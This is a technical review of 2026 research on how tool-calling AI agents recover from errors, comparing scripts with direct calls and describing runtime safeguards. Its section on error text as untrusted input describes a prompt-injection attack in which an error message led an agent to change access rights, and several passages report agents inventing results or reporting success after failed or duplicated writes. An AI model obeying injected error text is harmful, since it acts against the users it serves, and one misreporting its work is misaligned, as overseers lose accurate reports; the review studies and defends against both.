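Models detect explicit errors much more reliably than wrong data. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models, one reasoning and one standard from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, on 24 multi-step BFCL tasks that change a simulated environment. The models called tools directly, one at a time. Most of the 1,920 trials included a single injected fault: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed argument or a plausible but wrong value.

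The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable trials where the call succeeded, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their standard counterparts, but changed their next action more often. Telling one pair of models to check every result made no measurable difference.

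A script could do better or worse than this. The invoice script would add a wrong amount to its total without the model seeing it, but a script could also compare every receipt with its invoice if the model included that check. Kraishan's agents wrote no scripts, so the study doesn't show which effect is larger.

After a fault, Kraishan's agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, depending on the fault. They got stuck on exactly the same call in under 2% of trials. Scripts make repetition easier because a corrected script usually still contains the earlier calls. When a script in Trofimov and Novikov's AppWorld recordings failed after at least one write call, the agent issued the same writes again in 70.6% of cases, though that figure counts a single repetition, not three calls in a row.

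Current models vary widely in how they handle failed writes. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) counts a fault as mishandled if the agent resends a write that had succeeded, or never resends one that hadn't. Claude Fable 5.1 mishandled the fault in 11.8% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 27.3% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 77.5%. About a third of those cases produced a duplicate effect, such as a second payment. Nearly all the others were repeats that changed nothing, for example because the application refused them.

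Very small models can become more likely to repeat a failed call when it stays in their context. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this in six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When the models chose among four possible calls, the probability of choosing the one that had just failed rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 once the call and its error were in the context. Most of the increase came from having the call's text in the context, regardless of the result. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect, but telling the models not to repeat the call didn't help.

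Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because the model was back in the situation that had led to the mistake. Gumaan found the same tendency when three of the models repaired short Python programs, where the error trace often includes the faulty line. The effect was weaker in larger models of the same family, so it may not matter for the much larger models that most developers use.

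### The same error in a different place

Where an error appears in the conversation can matter as much as its wording. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested this with 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, all calling tools directly. In the controlled tests, the model was supposed to repeat the call after a temporary failure, correct it if the error explained a mistake in it, and stop and tell the user after a permanent failure, such as a missing permission.

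In the first study, some agents received the error unchanged, as an ordinary tool result. Others received the same result with a sentence of advice at the end, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." For a third group, the software deleted the failed call and its result, then added a note to the user's original message that contained the call, the error and the same advice. The table shows how often five of the models responded correctly. Each figure is based on 60 scenarios.

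| Model | Temporary failure, error unchanged | Temporary, advice in result | Temporary, note in user's message | Permanent failure, error unchanged | Permanent, note in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 43% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 98% | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

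Most of these models gave up too easily after a temporary failure, and advice helped some of them only when it was in the user's message. The advice included the correct response, so the test measures whether a model follows advice, not whether it can diagnose an error.

Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite problem and kept calling the tool after permanent failures. Telling it not to call any tool again never worked, but the model stopped in 59 of 60 scenarios when the software kept the failed exchange and put the note in a new user message after it.

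A second study tested this last arrangement with new scenarios. Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly after 95% of permanent failures when the error was unchanged, 2% when the note replaced the failed exchange, and 100% when the failed exchange stayed and the note followed in a new message. For the other model families, replacing the exchange and keeping it worked about equally well on average. Woo and colleagues also inserted errors at 30 places in recorded sessions of a coding agent, Qwen Code. Adding the note in a new message raised the share of correct next actions by 34 percentage points over the unchanged error for both models they tested.

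They then built the arrangement into the software that runs the model. This software had to recognise and classify errors from their text. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, success after explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models of 32 to 70 billion. A client that was given the exact kind of each fault scored another 17 to 19 points higher, although it put its advice in the tool result. The automatic rules gave the right advice for only 30% of the errors, so better information about the failure probably accounts for much of the difference. On Kraishan's tasks, neither method helped.

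The notes helped most clearly in a small test where a data service denied a coding agent access. The agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the notes, but in only seven of 12 without them. In the other five, it wrote a file of invented results.

These results suggest that a harness that runs scripts should keep the failed script in the context and add the report as a new message. This is an extrapolation, because a note about one failed lookup is much simpler than a report on 20 charges. The advice about temporary failures would be dangerous after a timed-out charge that may have gone through. Woo and colleagues say that software should give that advice only for calls safe to repeat.

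### Error text as untrusted input

An error message can contain text that neither the user nor the harness wrote. A billing service might quote a customer's note in it, and a malicious server can put anything there. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in such text, hoping the model will follow them.

Felendler and colleagues tested this with a database server they built. One of its tools always raised an error with an attacker's instructions in the message. The user had asked only for a list of people, but the agent read the error and rewrote its script. The new script first changed access rights, as the message instructed, and then ran the user's query. The sandbox didn't prevent this because the script used only tools it was allowed to call. The attack worked with both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

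The paper offers thin evidence for its claim that this attack is exclusive to agents that write scripts. Its results show which attacks worked in each mode but give no success rates. It also reasons that direct agents treat errors only as feedback, but a direct agent, too, reads error messages before choosing its next call. The attack may still be more damaging with scripts, because a rewritten script can carry out several unwanted actions before the model or a person has another chance to intervene.

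In another of their tests, the attack contained no instructions. A lookup tool returned a different person's identifier, and the script passed it to the next query, which returned that person's records without an error. The paper lists direct agents as unaffected, but a model that read the identifier probably would not have known it was wrong either.

Rai ran a small pilot that found no extra risk from scripts. Instructions hidden in tool results succeeded in 9.3% of runs with scripts (about 10 of 108) and 14.8% with direct calls (about 16 of 108), a difference that could easily be chance. The pilot used one model, Qwen3.8-27B, on six tasks. Only one style of attack worked, and Rai wrote both the attacks and the defence.

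The two studies put the instructions in different places, so their findings are compatible. A script can process an ordinary tool result without the model reading it, so an attack hidden there may never reach the model. An error that stops the script does reach the model, just when it is about to write new code. Scripts could therefore make an agent safer from attacks in results but more exposed to attacks in errors. To test this, researchers would have to put the same attacks in both results and errors, and run the same current models with scripts and with direct calls.

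Both studies also tested defences. Felendler and colleagues had a separate model check results and error messages for instructions before the agent read them. Together with their other safeguards, this blocked every attack they demonstrated, but they didn't test attackers who knew about the defences. Rai's screening roughly halved the attack success rate and blocked none of 343 harmless calls. No attack succeeded when the agent had only the two or three tools a router picked for the task, mostly because the tool the attacker needed wasn't among them. A harness could apply the same idea by limiting a repaired script to the tools the original used.

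*ToolHazard* (2026) found substantially more successful injections when tools returned free-form text than when they returned JSON or YAML, which is another reason to report errors in fixed fields. Woo and colleagues' method copies the tool's error text into a user message, and they warn that models tend to give the text more authority there. To reduce this risk, a harness could write the user message itself, using invoice numbers and fixed reason codes such as `card_declined`, and leave the bank's wording in the tool result.

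## Reports and measurements from deployed systems

An error report is only useful if the code that ran was the code the model wrote. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, using recordings of 47,828 shell commands that Claude Code and Codex issued on Windows during everyday work. The commands came from 261 sessions by six developers at one company over 11 weeks. Some commands changed before reaching the interpreter, often without an error. This is the strongest evidence from real use. Most other evidence comes from companies describing their own products.

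### How a correct script changes before it runs

A shell command passes through several programs before it takes effect. The harness puts the command inside a wrapper, the operating system passes the result to a shell, and the shell may pass part of it to another program, such as Python. Each program has its own rules for quotation marks and backslashes, so one can remove a character that the next one needs.

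On Windows, Claude Code runs commands in Git Bash, a version of the Bash shell. The software underneath Git Bash can merge pairs of backslashes, and it cuts off a quoted argument after 8,186 characters. Suppose the model wants to count the disputes in a file of customer notes before it charges anyone:

```bash
python - <<'EOF'
import re
notes = open("notes.txt").read()
print(len(re.findall("\\bdisputed\\b", notes)))
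EOF
```

The code is correct. Python turns each `\\b` into `\b`, which marks the edge of a word in a search pattern. But if each double backslash becomes a single one before the code reaches Python, Python receives `"\bdisputed\b"` and reads each `\b` as a backspace character. The notes contain no backspaces, so the script prints 0. An agent that relied on that count would then charge customers who had disputed their bills.

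Rerunning the recorded commands would have been unsafe, so Yang and colleagues sent each one through the same wrapper to a small program that recorded what arrived and ran nothing. They counted a change only if it would have made the receiving shell behave differently.

Claude Code's Bash tool changed 902 of the 7,491 commands (12.0%) that contained a backslash pair, an embedded block of text like the script above, or at least 1,000 characters. It changed no other Bash commands, so the rate for all Bash commands is about 2.8%. The rate was 67% for commands with a backslash pair, and the tool changed every command of 8,000 characters or more. Of the 663 commands that ran with altered backslashes, 535 (80.7%) did the wrong thing without reporting an error. Commands that were cut off at the end always failed with an error.

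The 12% probably reflects this company's work more than that of Windows users in general. Two outside developers also supplied recordings, and only 7 of their 657 comparable Windows commands changed. Claude Code changed no commands on Linux, but harnesses that type commands into a terminal changed some, for example because a tab character triggered the shell's automatic completion.

The errors that did appear were misleading. The Windows sessions contained 426 Bash or Python parse errors, and 306 of them came from text that was valid when the model wrote it. The agent saw each one as a mistake in its own code. Of these 306 errors, it recovered from 162 by trying again, gave up on 30 after retrying, and never retried the other 114.

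People who study agents can also mistake delivery failures for model errors. Yang and colleagues had human annotators label 102 failures, and the annotators attributed 56 to the delivery of the command. A language model that read the transcripts attributed 97 of the 102 to the agent's model. The models themselves wrote the faulty line breaks in the BFCL test, but that test would have missed a lost backslash because Patel and colleagues removed punctuation before comparing arguments.

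Most of these commands came from ordinary coding work, not from scripts that call tools through stubs. The result matters most for a harness that starts its scripts through a Windows shell. Anthropic's hosted sandbox runs on Linux and is probably less affected, though the study didn't test it. Direct calls avoid the shell when a tool takes structured arguments, but the server can still alter those arguments. One server that fetches web pages changed a backslash in an address to a forward slash and reported success.

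### Sending the script as a file

Yang and colleagues built a fix called INTACT, which saves the command in a file and gives the shell a short instruction to read it, so the text never passes through the step that alters it. When there is no safe way to pass the command, as with multi-line commands in the old Windows command prompt, INTACT blocks the command and reports the reason.

During the last three weeks of recording, INTACT sent 3,577 Claude Code commands this way, including all 227 that would otherwise have changed. None of the commands that ran changed, and sending them this way added about 4 milliseconds to each. The study doesn't report whether the developers' work went better as a result.

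Its benchmark comes closer to answering that. The researchers took failed runs on three Windows setups and replayed the same recorded actions, repairing only how the commands were delivered. The task then succeeded in 137 of the 173 failures (79.2%) that involved an altered command. As a check, they replayed 187 failures without an altered command, and none succeeded. In live runs on Claude Code's Bash setup, three older open models passed 125 of 201 tasks with the repair and 109 without it. The researchers have an interest in the result, since a company's desktop agent uses INTACT, but the check on unaltered commands makes the result hard to dismiss.

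Telling the model about the problem helped much less. A description of how the commands were transmitted raised the score on the same 201 tasks only from 109 to 112, since the model can't repair a step it doesn't control, even with a good error message.

In one test, 13 models had to save a code change with a message that contained quotation marks, through a PowerShell setup that strips them. All 13 wrote a correct command, but only 1 of 39 runs saved the intended message. In 19 runs, the agent failed but reported success.

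### Eighteen runs in Goose

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) published a comparison of scripts and direct tool calls in Goose, its open-source agent harness. The account centres on Port of Context, the company that built the script mode being tested. The agent had to search GitHub and Hacker News for recent mentions of "code mode" and post a digest to Slack. It delivered the digest in 100% of runs with scripts and 56% of runs with direct calls.

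Those percentages come from very few runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each did the task three times in each mode, for nine runs per mode, so 56% is five successes out of nine. If the two modes were equally reliable, all four failures would still occur in the same mode about 8% of the time.

The explanation for the failures is more convincing than the percentages. Model providers limit how many tokens a customer can send per minute, and an agent that makes direct calls one at a time resends every earlier result to the model on each pass. If each of the four searches returns *r* tokens, the passes after the first carry *r*, 2*r*, 3*r* and 4*r* tokens of results, and the final reply after the Slack post carries another 4*r*, for a total of 14*r*. The agent had often exceeded the limit by then. Requesting all four searches in one turn would have reduced the total to 8*r*.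 A script keeps the results in the sandbox and sends almost none of them to the model.

The failures therefore depended on the customer's limit as well as the calling mode. A higher limit, or a harness that retried after a minute, might have prevented them.

A delivered digest could also be wrong. Sonnet searched for the two words separately instead of as a phrase, got around 25,000 results, and reported similarly broad totals as mentions in every digest it posted. In two of its three runs with scripts, GPT-5.4 reported the length of the returned list, which the server capped at 50, instead of the field with the true total. One digest gave 122 mentions when there were about 4,640.

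| | Scripts | Direct calls |
|---|---|---|
| Digests posted | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Digests with no counting error mentioned in the article | 4 | 4 |
| Average cost per run | $0.20 | $0.41 |
| Average input tokens per run | 31,800 | 93,600 |

By this count, scripts produced no more correct digests than direct calls did. They were clearly cheaper.

GPT-5.4's mistake is easy to make in a script. Port of Context's server declared the full structure of its results, and its sandbox checks types before running any code, but neither prevented the mistake because the length of a list is a valid number.

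### Problems that builders describe

Red Hat's *Code execution with MCP* (2026) describes codemode-lite, the company's experimental server that replaces 38 tools with one that runs Python. Red Hat compared it with direct tool calls on a single task involving search, calendars and code repositories, using Claude Opus. The agent that called tools directly finished in 10 calls and 21 turns, with no failures. The agent that wrote scripts needed 15 calls, partly because it had to look up its tools and retry some calls, and took 25 turns.

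The post's headline claim is a 53% cut in token overhead, but it doesn't explain how Red Hat calculated that figure. It also reports that the context was 35% smaller on the first turn and 27% smaller at its peak. These figures could be accurate for this task and still be a poor guide to the savings on other tasks.

Red Hat also had to deal with inconsistent responses from servers. Its host software removes MCP's packaging from each result and parses any JSON inside the text, so the script receives ordinary Python data. It also cleans up the arguments the script sends, since models often pass an empty value for an optional argument. Rai found that scripts do much better when the model knows the return shape. Parsing gives the script clean data but doesn't tell the model which keys to expect, and Red Hat still saw smaller models read the wrong keys.

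Server faults of this kind seem familiar to developers who write MCP servers. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* reports a survey of 55 developers, who had encountered an average of 20 of the 27 kinds of fault listed. The survey doesn't measure how often each kind occurs.

Smaller models also got tool names wrong in Red Hat's tests. Gemini Flash, for example, wrote `list_events` for a tool named `list-events`. Python doesn't allow hyphens in function names, so a programmer would naturally write the underscore too. In a direct call, the model would have copied the name from the schema.

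codemode-lite normally keeps one container running between scripts, so the second script can use variables from the first. On machines without container software, a lighter option starts a new process for each script and keeps no data between them. If the container crashes, the next script restarts it, presumably without the old variables. According to Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works*, Cloudflare's runtime intercepts each tool call before it runs and keeps a log in a database that outlasts the request. This log could show which charges a failed script had completed, but Cloudflare gives no figures on how well recovery works.

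Pydantic wrapped more than 40 tools of its monitoring service, Logfire, as functions that agents can call from Monty, a Python interpreter it also makes. It lists the models' usual coding mistakes as confusing two ways of reading a field, forgetting `await`, and writing an empty function with a comment to fill it in. An empty function may run without an error and do nothing.

The script that Pydantic offers as a good example has several weak points. A model wrote it, with light editing, to find which software release had slowed a service down. It runs three queries together with `asyncio.gather`, so if one fails, the script loses the results of the other two. It also stops with an error if the alert has no recorded time, if no measurement is above the threshold, or if no release came before the slowdown. If two releases came before the slowdown, it names whichever one the query returned first,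 and the query doesn't sort them.

None of this does lasting harm, because the script only reads data. Neither Pydantic nor Red Hat reports how often parallel calls fail in practice or how their agents handle those failures.

Pydantic kept its older tools because they are faster for simple lookups, but says scripts are clearly better for jobs with several steps. It tested this on dozens of cases but published no success rates. The savings figures it cites come from Anthropic and Cloudflare.

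### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic reports an average improvement of 11% on search tasks, with 24% fewer input tokens, when Claude can filter web results in code. The detailed results are in Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026):

| Benchmark | Model | Basic search | Search filtered by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (find one obscure fact) | Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 46.6% |
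| BrowseComp | Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 61.6% |
| DeepSearchQA (find every correct answer) | Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6% | 59.4% |
| DeepSearchQA | Opus 4.6 | 69.8% | 77.3% |

The 11% is the average gain in percentage points; relative to the starting scores, the average gain is about 25%. Using fewer tokens does not always lower the cost, because prices differ by type of token. Weighted by price, Opus 4.6 used more tokens with filtering than without.

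These gains are larger than those in most of the controlled comparisons, probably because the task involves reading web pages. These pages are long and mostly irrelevant, so a script that discards the useless parts leaves the model with much less to read.

In Anthropic's internal tests on other work, scripts left accuracy unchanged. They cut billed input tokens by about 38% on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telecoms companies, they raised the cost by about 8% because the agent usually makes only one or two calls per turn. This result is easier to believe because Anthropic published it in its own product documentation even though it is unflattering.

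### Time limits in Anthropic's sandbox

Anthropic limits each piece of Python to 90 seconds, which evidently doesn't include time spent waiting for a tool, since the sample error in its documentation shows a call that waited 270 seconds. That wait has its own limit of about four minutes, and the container's 30-day lifetime doesn't extend it. If a charge needs a manager's approval and the manager takes ten minutes, the call times out while the container is still available. Each response also includes the container's expiry time, which is easy to mistake for the call's deadline, but Anthropic warns that the call times out earlier.

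After about five minutes without activity, the platform saves the container and restores it when a request includes its identifier. While a tool call is waiting for its result, the application must send the identifier with that result, or the platform rejects the request. In other cases, a missing identifier causes no error, and the work continues in a new container. Anthropic's code execution page warns that this can happen even partway through a long turn that the platform has paused.

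Other sandboxes have tighter limits. Port of Context's has a 10-second limit, according to an AAIF article. Whether that includes time spent waiting for tools is unclear from the article. If it does, a loop that charges 20 customers at two seconds each would stop after about five.

Rate limits also affect scripts, though less visibly than in the Goose test. Anthropic counts every call from a script separately, so a loop of 50 searches counts as 50 calls toward the limit. Li (2026), in *Reproduce Claude's agentic search benchmark scores in the Messages API*, warns that when calls to Anthropic's own search tools exceed the limit, the error appears only in the output inside the sandbox, where Claude usually tries again. A benchmark run can then score lower than it should without any error in the developer's application log.

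### Comparison with the controlled studies

The reports and experiments agree most closely on which jobs cost less when agents use scripts. They also agree that models make mistakes when they have to guess a tool's names and keys.

Scripts usually need fewer passes through the model, but Red Hat's code-writing agent took extra turns. It had to find its tools first, while the direct agent had every schema from the start. Port of Context's 44-point lead in delivery is far larger than the average differences in the benchmark comparisons, which measured whether the work was correct. The lead disappears when wrong digests count as failures.

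The evidence is less consistent for small models. Anthropic's platform doesn't support programmatic tool calling for Claude Haiku 4.5, although the model scored about four points higher with scripts than with direct calls in the BFCL test. The documentation gives no reason for the exclusion, so it isn't good evidence that the model writes poor scripts.

A bigger gap in these reports is work that stops halfway. Trofimov and Novikov point out that an ordinary error in an agent's code is enough to cause this, so any deployed agent that can change data may face the problem. None of the builders mentions a duplicate payment or message. Duplicates may be rare, but most of the tasks the builders describe only read data, and nobody reports searching the services' records for repeated writes. The agents in the LIMBO experiments usually reported success after creating a duplicate, so a builder who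 relied on an agent's final message would rarely have noticed one.

The builders also had better tools than many developers will have. Port of Context wrote the server for its own test, and Pydantic wrapped its own service. In Afsar's random sample of 400 public servers, 150 failed to start properly for reasons other than missing credentials or an unavailable package. On the servers that ran, 58.8% of the tools had no annotations about whether a call changes data or is safe to repeat.

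A company that sees fewer failures after switching to scripts can't tell how much of the improvement came from the scripts. It may have changed the model, prompts or tools at the same time. The study of altered commands recorded thousands of calls, but it can't show whether scripts failed more often than direct calls would have on the same work, because the developers didn't do that work both ways. A company could find out by randomly assigning similar jobs to the two modes and comparing the services' own records, but none of these reports describes doing this.

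## Building a reliable runtime for tool-calling scripts

Even without such a comparison, a developer can guard against most of the failures described so far. The safeguards belong mainly in the runtime, the part of the harness that runs scripts and passes their calls to the tools. This is because a developer can write the runtime once and test it thoroughly, whereas a model writes new code for every job. No study has tested all the measures together, so the table gives the closest test of each one.

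| Measure | Closest test |
|---|---|
| Include return shapes in the stubs | Scripts |
| Convert and check each result in the stub | Direct calls only |
| Check syntax and types before any call | Scripts, as part of a larger system |
| Treat reads and writes differently | Scripts, as part of a larger system |
| Limit parallel calls and return one outcome for each | Proposed |
| Repeat a write only under its original key | Direct calls only |
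| Have the runtime assign the keys | Direct calls only |
| Log completed writes and reuse their results | Scripts |
| Save intermediate results in files | Proposed |
| Hold writes back, or undo them | Direct calls only |
| Report each call as completed, failed or uncertain | Proposed |
| Compare the final data with the task | Proposed |
| Fall back to direct calls within a budget | Scripts, on ten tasks |

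### Checks before the first call

For the invoice job, the harness could generate these stubs:

```python
class Invoice(TypedDict):
    id: str
    amount: int
    note: str

class Receipt(TypedDict):
    payment_id: str
    amount: int

async def list_overdue_invoices() -> list[Invoice]: ...     # READ
async def charge_invoice(invoice_id: str) -> Receipt: ...   # WRITE
```

The model's input now shows that invoices have notes, which may prompt the model to read them. `post_message` has no stub, so the model has to post the summary with a direct call after reading the results.

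A type checker can use the same declarations. If the script reads `receipt["total"]`, the checker rejects the script before it makes the first charge, whereas Python alone would stop only after that charge. Parsing the whole script before running it catches faulty line breaks, and many checkers also flag a missing `await`. If a server doesn't declare its return shapes, the developer can call each read tool a few times and write down the shapes it returns.

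The stub should also turn whatever the server sends into the declared shape. This one repairs the `find_invoices` tool, which returned a list, a single record or a sentence:

```python
async def find_invoices(customer: str) -> list[Invoice]:
    raw = await call("find_invoices", customer=customer)
    if raw == "No invoices found":
        return []
    if isinstance(raw, dict):
        raw = [raw]
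    return validate(list[Invoice], raw)
```

Only that exact sentence counts as "no matches". Any other text, such as a timeout message, fails validation and raises an error. If the response to a write fails validation, the write must not count as failed, because the customer may have paid even if the receipt is malformed.

ToolPro, the system in *Beyond Static Endpoints*, goes further. It first checks that the program calls the tools the task requires, has the necessary loops and conditions, and passes results from earlier reads to later calls. The server then rewrites the program into a restricted form in which every outside call goes through one function and is labeled READ or WRITE. It compiles the program and makes a limited number of repairs based on the compiler's messages. On one set of tasks, programs by GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash always succeeded, and those by the smaller Qwen3-Coder-Flash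 succeeded 80% of the time. These programs were in Rust, which is stricter than Python, so the rates may differ for Python programs.

### The invoice job in two scripts

The first script only reads:

```python
invoices = await list_overdue_invoices()
save("invoices.json", invoices)
for invoice in invoices:
    print(invoice)
```

The model reads 20 short records and finds a dispute in the note on INV-12. It then writes the second script:

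```python
invoices = load("invoices.json")
due = {i["id"]: i["amount"] for i in invoices if i["id"] != "INV-12"}

charges = await settle(
    charge_invoice,
    [{"invoice_id": number} for number in due],
    check=lambda args, receipt: receipt["amount"] == due[args["invoice_id"]],
)
save("charges.json", charges)

paid = [c for c in charges if c["status"] == "completed"]
print(len(paid), "paid, total", sum(c["result"]["amount"] for c in paid))
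print("Needs attention:", [c for c in charges if c["status"] != "completed"])
```

If one card is declined and one charge times out, the model receives a count of 17 paid customers and the details of the other two. The receipts are in a file, so a later refund doesn't require another search. Anthropic suggests saving intermediate results this way in its post on code execution with MCP. A persistent session would also keep the receipts, but only until it expires or crashes.

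The runtime provides `settle`, so the model doesn't have to choose an error-handling construct each time:

```python
async def settle(tool, calls, check, limit=5):
    slots = asyncio.Semaphore(limit)
    halted = False

    async def one(args):
        nonlocal halted
        async with slots:
            if halted:
                return {"args": args, "status": "not sent"}
            try:
                result = await tool(**args)
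                correct = check(args, result)
            except Refused as error:
                return {"args": args, "status": "failed", "reason": error.code}
            except Exception as error:
                return {"args": args, "status": "uncertain", "reason": str(error)}
            if not correct:
                halted = True
                return {"args": args, "status": "wrong result", "result": result}
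            return {"args": args, "status": "completed", "result": result}

    return await asyncio.gather(*(one(args) for args in calls))
```

Because `one` turns ordinary errors into outcomes, `gather` waits for every call and returns a list in the original order. The stub raises `Refused` only if the response confirms that the service did nothing, such as when the bank declines a card. Every other error counts as uncertain because, as Zhu and colleagues note, an HTTP error alone doesn't prove that nothing happened.

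Capping open calls at five helps the script stay within the service's rate limit. It also limits the damage from a wrong amount. If the billing system starts charging customers ten times what they owe, at most five overpay before `settle` stops sending charges.

### One route for every write

Every stub for a write should go through the same function in the runtime. In outline:

```python
async def send_write(job, tool, args):
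    key = f"{job}/{tool.name}/{identity(tool, args)}"
    past = log.find(key)
    if past and past.status == "completed":
        return past.response
    log.write(key, "started", args)
    response = await tool.send(args, idempotency_key=key)
    log.write(key, "completed", response)
    return response
```

The charge for INV-08 might have the key `job-118/charge_invoice/INV-08`. If the request times out, the runtime can resend it a few times under that key, which removed most duplicates in Li's experiments. After a definite refusal, no money has moved, so the runtime can issue a new key for a second attempt. Some services would return the stored refusal if it reused the old key.

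If the service doesn't accept idempotency keys, neither the runtime nor its HTTP library should resend the write automatically. The runtime can look for the payment if the service guarantees a maximum delay. Otherwise it has to report the outcome as uncertain. The runtime can repeat reads freely within the rate limit.

The shared function should also check permissions. Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns* advises developers to enforce permissions and approvals in the code that handles each call, before the call takes effect. OpenClaw, another agent harness, applies the same approval policy to every call from a script as it does to direct calls. A person can then reject one charge without judging the whole script.

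### Recognising an operation in new code

The `identity` function must return the same key when a rewritten script repeats an operation. Identifiers from the model were unreliable in Trofimov and Novikov's pilot, so the runtime needs another source. Pan and Hou (2026) propose in *Agent-First Tool APIs* that each tool's description list the fields that make up its key. For `charge_invoice`, that would be the invoice number. The keys would then stay the same even if the rewritten script changed the loop, the variable names or the order of the charges.

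The job number in the key distinguishes separate requests. Two monthly charges to the same customer may have identical arguments, and the runtime shouldn't suppress the second. But a repaired version of this month's script must keep this month's job number.

Adding a product to a cart has no such field, and Trofimov and Novikov conclude that a record of past calls is not enough in that case. For such tools, the runtime has to use the sequence of calls as well as their content, or switch the agent back to direct calls.

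### Durable execution and replay

Workflow systems have long survived crashes by logging the result of each step, a method called durable execution. After a crash, the system replays the program, which means running it again from the start but returning the recorded result of each completed step instead of repeating the step. The program soon reaches the point where it stopped and continues from there.

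Cloudflare applies the method to scripts in its experimental Code Mode package. The runtime gives each call a sequence number, marks it as "executing" before sending it, and marks it as "applied" after recording the result. According to Cloudflare's *Create a durable Code Mode runtime*, the history and any pending approvals survive when the platform unloads an idle agent. A script can therefore wait for a manager's approval without staying in memory.

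Replay depends on the program making the same calls in the same order, but a model that repairs a script may change the calls or their order. Suppose the log contains the invoice list as call 1 and the first charge as call 2, and the new script checks the exchange rate before charging anyone. The exchange-rate lookup is now call 2, so a runtime that matches calls only by number would return the receipt from the first charge instead of the exchange rate.

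ToolPro instead matches writes to log entries by tool and arguments. Each time the repaired program reaches a write, the runtime returns the result from the earliest unused matching entry, or sends the write if there is none. A program meant to add the same product twice still works, because each entry can be used only once per run.

If the runtime only matches calls against the log, it could still reuse a result that no longer holds. Suppose the first script added a lamp to a cart and then failed, and the repaired script empties the cart, adds the lamp and places the order. The runtime would empty the cart, return the logged result for the lamp without adding it again, and place the order with an empty cart. ToolPro turns replay off if completed writes change. It would catch this error if it required the new script's writes to begin with exactly the logged sequence.

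On three sets of realistic tasks, ToolPro raised accuracy from 60% to 93% and cut the average time from 30 seconds to 18, compared with step-by-step calls. When the researchers turned replay off in 15 runs, those runs took 20% longer and three fell back to direct calls, compared with none of the 15 runs with replay on. The researchers did not report duplicate writes in this comparison, so it is better evidence that replay saves time than that it makes scripts safer.

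A log also leaves a gap between when a service acts and when the runtime records the result. *Nexus* (2026) tested this by crashing an agent in that gap during a job with six fixed stages. In six runs, a log combined with a service that recognised keys produced no duplicates. When the runtime paused on the unknown result and the caller later told it to retry, there were six duplicates. Zhu and colleagues point out that storing the request on the agent's side can't make up for a missing check at the service.

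If a call is still marked as "executing" after a crash, the runtime therefore has to resend it under the same key or query the service. Cloudflare's runtime does neither when it cleans up an abandoned run; it marks the run as an error and leaves the developer to resolve the open call. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes a design for coding agents that checks the live systems whenever a job resumes. It rebuilds the current state from those systems rather than relying on the agent's memory of its session, and it looks for an existing effect before each write.

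OpenClaw avoids replay by saving a snapshot of the paused script's memory and continuing from it. This works well for a script that is waiting for something, but it can't repair a faulty script, since the snapshot contains the same code.

### Holding writes back and undoing them

A runtime could also try to keep a failed script from making lasting changes. It can hold the writes until the script succeeds, or send them immediately and undo them if the script fails. Three systems from 2026 use one or both of these methods. Their tests used agents that call tools directly, so applying the results to scripts is an extrapolation.

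*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps file changes in a separate copy of the files, which the agent sees as if it were the original. It holds messages and other outgoing actions in an outbox. At the end, Cordon checks the whole set of changes against the user's request and the rules, then applies or discards it. Before applying any changes, it writes a list of them so that it can finish or reverse them after a crash.

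In the main test, Cordon stopped the forbidden action in all 45 workflows, such as sending out information derived from a secret. The researchers' imitations of existing defences stopped 14. This test measures protection against unwanted actions more than recovery from errors. A smaller test of recovery repeated five failed runs three times each. Cordon undid the file changes in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the work could continue every time. Cleaning up with Git, the version-control program, worked in 12 of the 15 cases and failed in the other three because Git didn't restore file permissions. If a crash interrupts a command that has partly run, Cordon leaves the case for a person to review.

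*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions by whether the runtime can delay or undo them. The runtime sends a hotel booking immediately and keeps a cancellation ready in case the job fails. It can delay a local file change, and it must hold an email until the whole job is ready to finish. Each tool has an adapter, about 17 lines of code, that specifies which kind of action it performs.

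On 30 simulated retail tasks, with a 30% chance of a fault in each call, Atomix finished 57% without leaving errors behind. Most of the alternatives managed 0% to 7%, but restoring the agent from a checkpoint did about as well, at 53%. The clearer difference came from a test of emails that should not have gone out because their job had failed:

| Arrangement | Unwanted emails sent, of 500 |
|---|---|
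| Atomix | 0 |
| Two other designs that also held the email | 0 |
| Restore the agent from a checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix, with email in the wrong class | 300 |
| Undo completed actions afterwards | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |

Holding the email is evidently what matters, along with a correct label. Once a mail server accepts a message, the sender no longer controls the recipient's copy. The sender can only send a correction, and the recipient may already have acted on the first email. Holding helps only until the message is released. If the request to send it then times out, the email may or may not have been sent, as with any other write. If a job releases two such actions and the second fails, Atomix can only report that the first went through.

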